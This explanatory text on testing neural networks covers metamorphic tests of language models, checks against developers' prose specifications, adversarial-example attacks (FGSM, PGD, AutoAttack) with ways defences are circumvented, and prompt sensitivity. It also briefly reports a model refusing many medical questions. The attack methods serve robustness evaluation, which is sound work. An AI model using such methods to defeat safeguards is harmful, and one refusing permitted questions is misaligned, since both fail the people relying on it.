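Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for 24 language tasks. They programmed 36 and applied them to four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, scoring how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which are old models as of late 2026. The average failure rate was 18% over 561,267 test executions, each comparing a source input with at least one follow-up.

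GPT-4 failed least often, at 14%, and Hermes 2 most often, at 21%. Failure rates varied far more between relations than between models. Two relations almost never failed, while the one that swaps two names and expects the opposite relationship failed 80% of the time.

A failed test doesn't always mean a faulty model, so three of the researchers checked a sample of the violations by hand. The paper's introduction reports a "true positive (FP) rate of around 60%", which is ambiguous because FP normally stands for false positive. The results section states that 62% of the sampled violations were real faults, so about 38% were false alarms. Terragni, one of the three authors, also gives a true positive rate of 62%. The paper gives the sample size as 937 violations in the introduction but 967 in the results.

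Multiplying 18% by 62% wouldn't give the models' true failure rate. The researchers sampled at most three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a combination that rarely failed counted as much as one that failed constantly. The average also hides a wide range. *LLMORPH* reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty transformation. Reversing two numbers is exact, but software that rewrites a sentence can easily change its meaning. In one test, "What is the capital of Chile?" became "What is the apitpul of Chile?" The relation still required the same answer, although a reader might not recognise the question. Other transformations were supposed to change the answer but altered the text too little.

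Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so the researchers used a small language model to score how similar they were. They treated a score above 0.8 as a match and, where a relation required different answers, a score below 0.4 as a difference. Terragni notes that this score effectively becomes part of the oracle. The scoring often failed to match "unknown" with a longer reply that meant the same, which caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. It also treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting answers about Charles II's relation to Charles I, although he was both.

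Repeating a failing test doesn't filter out false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran every failing test nine more times. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by bad transformations. A model's answers vary from run to run, but a question garbled by a bad transformation is garbled in every run. If a test fails every time, that may therefore be a reason to check the test before the model.

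### Rules written in prose

Some developers of language models have written something closer to a full specification, but in ordinary prose. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Among other things, these documents cover what a model must refuse and how it should treat the people it talks to.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It extracted 118 statements of desired behaviour from these documents and used GPT-4.1 to write 20 prompts for each, 2,360 in all. Another model judged whether each answer complied with the statement, using some examples of good and bad behaviour.

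The main comparison tested whether a developer's model follows the developer's own rules, as judged by the developer's own model, which is a low bar. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. These figures don't show how often the models broke the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the prompts to draw out both good and bad answers. Each rule was also tested with only twenty prompts. Even if those had been a random sample of real conversations, passing all twenty would rule out only failure rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence.

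Xie and colleagues report that OpenAI has since released its own prompts and software for measuring how well models follow the Model Spec, and that a 2026 study by Jakkli and colleagues compares successive generations of models with their developers' rules. They also note that all such tests are hard to interpret because the documents and the models change on separate schedules, and outsiders don't know which version of the rules a developer used in training. A model that breaks a current rule may therefore have learned an older version of it.

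A prose specification lacks the precision that made the price list useful. Under OpenAI's rules on imminent harm, as Ahmed and colleagues quote them, the model should try to prevent the harm, but should also disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. In one test, several models responded to an emergency with instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and the judge marked all the responses as non-compliant. The researchers considered this a mistake, since CPR might have saved the person. But the responses broke the rule as written, so it is hard to say whether the specification or the judge was at fault.

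Sometimes a specification's rules conflict, so that no answer can satisfy them all. Xie and colleagues divided the Model Spec into 405 rules and used a language model to look for pairs that conflict. It found 13 candidates, of which the researchers confirmed five. One rule forbids changes to a user's text that the user didn't ask for, and another requires code to run without syntax errors. If a user submits code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only code in reply, the model has to break one of them. OpenAI's staff responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally.

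Translating the rules into logic would make such conflicts easier to find, but Xie and colleagues argue that it would lose too much. The Model Spec depends on the difference between "must", "should" and "may", and on defaults that don't apply in special circumstances. They therefore kept the original text and used a language model to interpret it, which produced eight false reports out of thirteen.

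A judge that is itself a network also has to be tested. It may share mistakes with the model it is judging, particularly if they come from the same developer. Ahmed and colleagues found that scores changed little when they averaged the verdicts of judges from three developers. This is some evidence against judges favouring their own developer's models, but several judges can still misapply a badly worded rule in the same way.

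The same weakness can appear when the specification is an exact formula. In a problem that Ladner and colleagues describe, one network draws a road scene with a car at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The specification requires the two distances to roughly match. If the second network misjudges distances, a picture with the car at the wrong distance can satisfy the specification.

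### How a network can pass and still be wrong

A loan network that refuses everyone can satisfy many partial specifications. It is robust, since no change to an application alters the decision, and monotonic, since it never approves a poorer applicant while refusing a richer one. It treats similar applicants alike, approves every group at the same rate (zero), and would make the same decision whatever the applicant's sex. Paraphrasing an application doesn't change the result, and a second network with the same defect would always produce the same decision.

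A few labelled examples would expose that network, and so would any relation that requires the answer to change. Subtler errors are harder to catch. Cho and colleagues had human labels for their source inputs, so they could count how often a metamorphic relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong. Their clearest figures are for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, because it has only three possible answers and needs no similarity score.

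| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 59% | 23% |
| Relation violated | 13% | 6% |

The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. In the 13% of tests where the relation failed although the original answer was right, some failures are false alarms, but the others are faults that a labelled test of the source input alone would have missed. The original answer was wrong in about 29% of tests, and roughly four-fifths of those tests still passed because the relation held. Cho and colleagues suggest this happens because a model that gets the original wrong often gets the follow-up wrong in a similar way.

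## How can a tiny change to an input flip the output?

Ordinary image classifiers easily violate local robustness, the requirement that a network keep its label when an input barely changes. In an example from Kohli and colleagues, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, about two of the 255 brightness steps, it labels the picture "race car", again with more than 99% confidence.

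An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. On handwritten digits, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to 0%, while random noise about 17 times larger left it at 51%. The altered images also often fooled other networks, including some with a different layout or different training images.

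### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier chooses between "chair" and "television" by computing one score, and answers "chair" if the score is positive:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker may move each input value by at most ε. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. Each move lowers the score a little, and together they lower it by

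ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and ε is 8/255, the worst-case shift is

3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8

Now suppose a tester moves every value by the same amount but tosses a coin for each direction. Most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is only

√3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 0.09

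The worst case is about 55 times larger. With weights of equal size, the ratio is always √n, so for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels it would be about 388.

If the score for a picture of a chair is 1, an attacker can flip the label by changing every pixel value by two brightness steps, which shifts the score by 1.2. A random change of eight steps per value has less than one chance in 10²⁸ of flipping it. A tester could try millions of random changes, see no failure, and wrongly conclude that the classifier is robust around this picture.

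Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% after the worst-case change with ε = 0.25. This ε is large, but the original digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the changed digits.

A deep ReLU network computes a single linear formula for all inputs that share an activation pattern, though it isn't linear overall. The same arithmetic therefore applies exactly within each pattern and often holds roughly across several.

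### Margin and sensitivity

How far an input is from a wrong label depends on two quantities. The first is the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 have a margin of 1.

The other quantity is how fast the scores can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖

for every pair of inputs. Let f be the gap between the winning class's score and another class's score, and let L be the largest such constant over the other classes. The label then can't change at any distance below

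margin / L

For the linear score above, L under the maximum-change distance is the sum of the absolute weights, 153.6. With a score of 1, the safe distance is 1/153.6, or about 0.0065, which is 1.7 brightness steps. This is consistent with the attack above, which needed two steps.

The formula gives the exact distance to the nearest failure for a linear score, but only a guaranteed minimum for a deep network, which may be much less steep near this input than at its steepest point. The constant is also hard to compute. Szegedy and colleagues bounded it by multiplying together the constants of the separate layers, which can overestimate it badly. Bollig's first network returns the larger of its two inputs, so if each input moves by at most 0.1, the output also moves by at most 0.1, and the constant is 1. But its first layer can double a change (x₁ − x₂ moves by up to 0.2) and its last layer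 can triple one by adding or subtracting three values, so the product is 2 × 3 = 6 and the resulting safe distance is six times too small. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each would give a product of 59,049. A small product rules out nearby adversarial examples, but there may be none even when the product is large.

### Why training produces fragile networks

The arithmetic explains how small changes can add up, but not why training produces networks where they do. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that there was still no widely accepted explanation more than a decade after adversarial examples were discovered.

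Goodfellow and colleagues argued that tiny changes can flip the output because networks behave almost linearly. Engineers favour components such as the ReLU because nearly linear networks are easy to train, but these networks keep responding in the same direction far from any training example. When the researchers moved an image steadily in the worst direction, the scores changed almost linearly and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that failures occur in tiny isolated pockets. Linearity could also explain why different networks make the same mistakes. When a deep network and a linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For a deep network and an RBF network, a strongly nonlinear kind that responds only near particular points, the figure was 54.3%.

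Linear pieces can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained ReLU networks on adversarial examples, which made the networks much harder to fool even though they were still built from linear pieces.

A second explanation is that the cause lies in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but a network learns to use anything that helps it predict the label. To test this, they took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes and changed each one slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a wrong label, for example "cat" for a dog. They then relabelled each photograph with that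 wrong label, so the whole collection looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% |

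Guessing would score 10%. In the last row, a network that learned only what a person can see in the training images would consistently give wrong answers. The actual network could reach 43.7% only by learning from the small changes, so those changes must carry information that also helps classify ordinary photographs.

In the opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that mainly kept the features used by a robust network. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network, so the training method alone doesn't cause the weakness. They acknowledge that a little of the accuracy in the random case may come from visible features that leaked through, and that another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, has constructed adversarial examples that don't use predictive patterns at all. The patterns may also be partly visible to people. The philosophical paper *Adversarial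 Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites experiments in which people agreed with the machine's labels more often than chance on images from two attack methods.

Other researchers attribute this sensitivity to the geometry of inputs with many dimensions. Suppose each input is a list of 3,072 independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, and a classifier gets 1% of such inputs wrong. Two random inputs are typically about 78 apart in Euclidean distance. But the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, however the errors are arranged. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises that distance only to 4.75. Photographs don't follow a bell curve, however, and Ilyas and colleagues changed a network's robustness without changing the number of dimensions.

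A shortage of training data may also contribute. Croce and Hein (2020) retested published defences on the same kind of small photographs in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and the two most robust networks had both used additional training data. Still, the networks trained on the "mislabelled" images did not fail on new photographs, as they should have if fragile patterns were only accidents of a small sample.

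Recent work examines the role of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern spread over many neurons. These patterns overlap, so slight changes to many unrelated features can add up to a false signal for one of them. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects superposition to the account of Ilyas and colleagues. On artificial data with features labelled robust or fragile in advance, robust training dropped exactly the fragile features.

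These accounts are largely compatible. A network could learn fragile patterns in the data and store them in superposition, and linearity could explain how small changes to the input add up to a large change in the output.

### Searching for failing inputs

Tiny random changes almost never flip the output, so testers search for failures with the same calculus that is used to train the network. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. To attack the network, testers keep the parameters fixed and compute the gradient, the set of rates at which the loss changes with each input value. They then use the gradient to adjust the input so that the loss rises.

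The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient)

If the gradient for the earlier three-pixel image (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) is (2, −0.5, 1), raising the first and third pixels and lowering the second will increase the loss. With ε = 0.04, the altered image is (0.54, 0.16, 0.84). Only the signs of the gradient's entries matter, because every pixel may change by the full ε.

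One step finds the worst case for a linear score, but in a deep network the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps:

1. Start from a random point in the neighbourhood of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient there, and move every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value has left the neighbourhood, move it back to the edge. With steps of 0.02, a first pixel at 0.53 would go to 0.55 and then back to 0.54.
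4. Repeat for a set number of steps, and perhaps start again from another random point.

Mądry and colleagues ran both searches on a network they had trained to resist them, with ε = 8/255:

| Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Every row uses the same network, and only the search improves. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, which is 45.8% here. A better search could lower this figure but not raise it, so it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

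Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all similar, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for this network. Croce and Hein later tested a published version with stronger attacks and measured 44% accuracy.

PGD can fail badly on other networks. A poor choice of step size makes the network look robust. The usual loss can also make the search fail. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten changes no label, but it raises a margin of 2 to 20. Softmax then gives the winning class a probability so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient becomes zero, so the search has no direction to follow.

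Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid such problems without any adjustment by the tester. It runs four searches with fixed settings:

- A version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- The same method with a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
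- Square Attack, which tries up to 5,000 random changes, keeps those that help, and never uses a gradient.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 networks from published papers on defences, leaving out those that behave randomly. All but one had lower robust accuracy than their papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of one network that classifies handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

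Searches can also find failures that don't come from changed pixels. Kohli and colleagues describe two ways of testing agents that learn by trial and error. One searches directly for situations where an agent scores badly, and the other trains a second model to predict which situations will make the agent fail. These methods found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed.

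### What a failed search shows

Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by running the network on it once. A search that finds none is much harder to interpret, because there may be none to find or the search may be poor. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender therefore has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one that does.

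Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all described as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven depended on making the gradient useless. One simple way is to round every brightness value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero, but adversarial examples still exist. To get round such a step, they ran the defence as designed but computed the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. For defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences, including Mądry and colleagues' method of training on adversarial examples, didn't depend on useless gradients.

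They also list signs that a search has failed: one gradient step beats many, random sampling finds failures that a gradient search misses, or a larger ε doesn't produce more failures. With ε = 0.5 under the maximum-change distance, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so if a network still seems to do better than guessing, the search has failed.

Defences kept failing even after testing improved. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen of these defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and circumvented all of them. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. As a result, the network's output jumps when the input changes slightly, and its gradient is useless for guiding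 an attack. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. Croce and Hein tested it with four searches. FAB found no failures, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and the four searches together reduced it to 18.5%.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. It still has that role, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. Old mistakes also recur. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that incorrect gradients undermined tests of a newer kind of defence, which uses an image-generating model to clean each input before classification.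 *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability.

Some current work aims to measure robustness across a range of ε instead of at a single value. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that a failed attack at one fixed ε can look like robustness, and combines attacks that each search for the smallest successful change to an image. The robust accuracy at any ε is then the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the smallest change found is larger than ε. Plotting this share against ε gives a curve, and two networks with the same robust accuracy at 8/255 may differ widely at 4/255. Each point on the curve is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the attacks may have missed a smaller successful change.

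### Are pixel changes an artificial threat?

Critics object that real attackers have little use for invisible changes. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down. If a classifier gets 3% of ordinary photographs wrong, an attacker who may submit anything can submit ordinary photographs until one is misclassified, which takes about 33 tries on average. An attacker who has to alter a physical object also can't set each pixel in the camera's image separately.

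The objection is a good reason not to treat robust accuracy as a measure of security. Small pixel changes are still useful for testing correctness, because the right answer is known. Goodfellow and Papernot call the usual neighbourhoods somewhat arbitrary, but explain that researchers keep them small so that people will agree that every image inside should have the same label. A network that changes its label within such a neighbourhood is wrong, whether or not anyone would carry out the attack.

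Networks also fail under changes that nobody designed to fool them, such as the darkened road that sent a simulated car towards the guardrail and the mirrored shark that a network labelled a washbasin. Ilyas and colleagues cite two 2019 studies as further evidence of fragility. Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that rotating and shifting a picture is enough to fool image classifiers, and Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built a benchmark of common corruptions, such as blur, snow and fog.

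Shifting or rotating an image often changes its pixel values by far more than the usual neighbourhoods allow. Even a shift of one pixel can do this. Rotating a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by 5 degrees moves its corners by about 14 pixels. A network that is robust to small changes in pixel values may therefore still fail on rotated images.

Rotations are easier to search, however. A rotation and a shift together take three numbers to describe, whereas a pixel attack on even a small colour image has 3,072 values to set. A tester can try every whole degree from −30 to 30, combined with every whole-pixel shift of up to three pixels in each direction, in 61 × 49 = 2,989 runs per image. This leaves the angles between whole degrees untested, but it doesn't use gradients, so it can find failures even when a defence makes the gradient useless.

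Making a network resist one kind of change may do little against others, so a tester concerned about fog has to test with foggy inputs. Athalye and colleagues note that training against the maximum-change distance gives only limited robustness under other distances, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that the protection doesn't extend to other kinds of attack.

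## How much do wording and formatting change a language model's answers?

Text has no unit of change as natural as a slight increase in a pixel's brightness. If a doctor's note reads "The patient reports chest pain", inserting "no" before "chest" adds three characters, counting the space, and reverses the meaning. Rewriting the note as "Chest pain is what the patient reports" moves nearly every word but keeps the meaning. A distance that counts altered characters would therefore be small for the edit that reverses the meaning and large for the one that preserves it.

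Researchers often use a second network to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how close the two lists are. This works better, but Alkaeed (2026) concedes in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* that such measures can miss a negation or a change in the stage of a disease.

Most testers therefore define a small change by its effect on the correct answer. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, accept a change if the correct answer stays the same and the text keeps everything needed to work it out. Common changes are:

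- formatting, such as capital letters, spacing and whether the options have letters or numbers
- the separator, meaning the character between worked examples in the prompt (the text given to the model)
- the order of the examples or the options
- paraphrases
- typing errors

Each is a metamorphic relation that requires the same answer. If the answers change anyway, the model is prompt-sensitive.

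### Large swings from small changes

Researchers usually measure prompt sensitivity with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They put every question into the same template, then change only the template and compare accuracy. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst templates.

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, which varied only features such as separators, letter case and spacing. It found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats, according to Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Typical gaps were smaller, and the models tested are now old.

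Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, made an even smaller change, varying only the character between the few worked examples that came before each question. They tried 30 characters on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic and professional subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The table gives the spread in percentage points. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

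| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

On MMLU, Gemma scored 60.2% with an exclamation mark between the examples and 30.8% with a question mark, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. These are the highest and lowest scores from 30 separators, though, and testing more separators could widen the gap but not narrow it. The standard deviation across the 30 separators was 6 points, which is still large.

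Su and colleagues also write that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead, which is a stronger claim than their tables support. When the three smaller models all get the same separator, Gemma leads on MMLU with a line break and Qwen leads with an exclamation mark, but Llama never comes first.

Some of this sensitivity is easy to remove. Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen's average score on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%. After ordinary fine-tuning (further training on example conversations), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's MMLU score varied by only about one point across all 30 separators.

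### Is the model at fault, or the marking?

Rewording a prompt can make a model fail a test by changing the format of its answer or the answer itself, and Alkaeed gives an example of each. A model had to diagnose a 72-year-old smoker with a cough and reply in a fixed format, with the diagnosis under the heading "answer". After a change in the prompt's vocabulary, it still gave the right diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but under the heading "My answer is". After a change in sentence structure, it diagnosed pulmonary oedema. A program that looks for the heading "answer" would fail both replies, although only the second would mislead a doctor.

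Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity is of the first kind. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve templates for each benchmark, and marked the answers in two ways. The first was the usual automatic method. For multiple-choice questions, this was log-likelihood scoring, in which the model doesn't write an answer and the software counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. For two of the benchmarks with open questions, the software extracted the answer from the model's text by fixed rules. In the second method, the model wrote its answer freely and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether it meant the same as the correct one.

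On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was only 0.5 percentage points. Model rankings also became more consistent. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order.

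A judge isn't always necessary. On a mathematics benchmark, the automatic method used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and its rank correlation was 0.96, the same as the judge's. The problems came from oracles that rejected correct answers in an unexpected form, or scored the model without having it write an answer.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, reached a similar conclusion by controlling what the models had learned. They trained some models on English text and others on a Spanish translation of it, then tested each in its own language. On easy science questions, log-likelihood scoring put the smallest English model 5.3 points ahead of its Spanish counterpart. When the same two models wrote their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. Both scores are low because answers had to match exactly, a strict test that could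 hide a real difference. The researchers propose scoring several wordings of every option and keeping the most probable, which reduced a false gap of more than 2 points to less than 1.

These results weaken the evidence from separators, because Su and colleagues appear to have scored their open models by log-likelihood. They let GPT-4o write its answers, and its spread on MMLU was even larger, at 45.6 points. But 28 of the 30 separators gave scores between 61% and 79%, and only the colon (49%) and the question mark (33%) fell below that range. The software also still extracted GPT-4o's answers with a fixed pattern, which the researchers had written after an earlier one failed. Someone would have to read the answers to find out whether GPT-4o got the questions wrong or the pattern missed its replies. Hua and colleagues' results don't resolve this, because their templates varied the instructions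 and answer formats, not the separators between worked examples.

Log-likelihood scoring, which picks the most probable option, is sometimes the better method. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested MedGemma, a medical model, on more than 5,000 questions. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered accuracy by 11.9%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 5.7%. Log-likelihood scoring was more accurate than every prompt they tried.

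### A steady average can hide changing answers

To check their judge against human marking, Hua and colleagues had annotators mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the twelve answers were all correct or all incorrect. The figure ranged from 52% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, to 88% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts.

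The researchers present this as evidence of stability. It also means that for 27% of questions, at least one template changed whether the model's answer was right. People marked the answers, and the model always chose its most probable token. Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with one template, and with a second it gets ten of those wrong but ten others right. Its accuracy is 80% both times, although 20 answers have changed.

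Sadrieh found the same pattern in four models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from which template was paired with which example, and a single template was rarely the best or worst consistently. This kind of sensitivity comes from the model, so better scoring of its answers won't remove it.

Wording can also change whether a model answers at all, and no marking scheme can recover an answer from a refusal. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) tested models on medical images. A Gemma model refused to answer one version of a question about pneumonia 1% of the time, but it refused 45% and 84% of the time on two versions that asked directly whether pneumonia was present.

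The oracle, which is the method used to score answers, probably causes most of the largest swings in benchmark averages, at least when instructions are paraphrased. Much of the variation on individual questions still comes from the model itself.

### Are newer models steadier?

Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models from 2025 and older open ones. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful version of each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

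| Model | Typing, spacing and missing-word errors | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

The commercial models were far less affected by stray quotation marks and blank lines, but no less affected by errors inside the text. The typing-error test gave every word a 50% chance of a mistake, so those changes were not small. Paraphrases caused little loss except for GPT-5, whose estimated loss is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12.4 points). The software counted only answers inside a particular tag, so some of the losses may again be formatting failures.

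Tests on models from 2026 are smaller, and their results are mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 questions about decisions and found no statistically reliable shift in how often four models made a particular kind of choice. This frequency is an average, like a benchmark score, so individual choices may still have changed even though it held steady.

*AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent a creature from another planet and scored how novel it was. GPT-6 Astra's average ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 depending on the wording. But each average covers only ten responses, and some rewordings changed the task. One specified a being that had "evolved" on its planet. Another used the word "organism", and all four models scored higher on it than on the original, so that word may have led them to give stranger answers.

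More capable models seem to answer more consistently when the wordings are equivalent. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) gave four versions of the same prompt to models that read medical images. It measured how well each model's answers agreed across the versions using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The strong models' answers agreed closely, but two weaker models scored 0.39 and 0.05. The models in comparisons like this differ in age, size and developer, so the results don't show that newer training methods make models more consistent.

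### What happens inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared what a model computes, layer by layer, for two prompts with the same meaning. Each layer turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. For a small difference between the hidden states, the model's output obeys roughly this limit:

|change in log probability of the correct token| ≤ size of the gradient × distance between the hidden states

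This resembles the Lipschitz bound for images, with distance measured inside the network instead of at its input. Most layers of an image classifier brought pictures of the same class closer together, but equivalent prompts moved farther apart in the language models. For one Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the distance grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last.

Typing errors pushed the hidden states furthest apart, followed by errors in spacing, case and punctuation, and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to misspelled words breaking into different tokens, while paraphrases leave most tokens unchanged. This fits the large losses Romanou and colleagues measured for typing errors.

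This explanation is still incomplete. A high limit allows a large change in the output but doesn't show that one occurs, and the formula is reliable only when the hidden states are close together. To test causation, Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to match at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. That supports their explanation, though matching the hidden states would be expected to bring the outputs closer anyway. The largest model they tested has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model.

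Clearer prompts may also help. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote eleven versions of each of 12,000 instructions. One model answered them, and another marked the answers out of 100. Marks varied less between versions of an instruction when their average was higher. This is partly because eleven marks that average 98 can't vary much when the maximum is 100. Some versions added ambiguity or irrelevant text, so a drop in quality wasn't always due to a flaw in the model.

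### What a single score leaves out

A benchmark score usually comes from one prompt template. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, the standard 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points, but this accounts only for the random sampling of questions. With 10,000 questions, the margin shrinks to 0.8 points, while the uncertainty from testing only one template stays the same.

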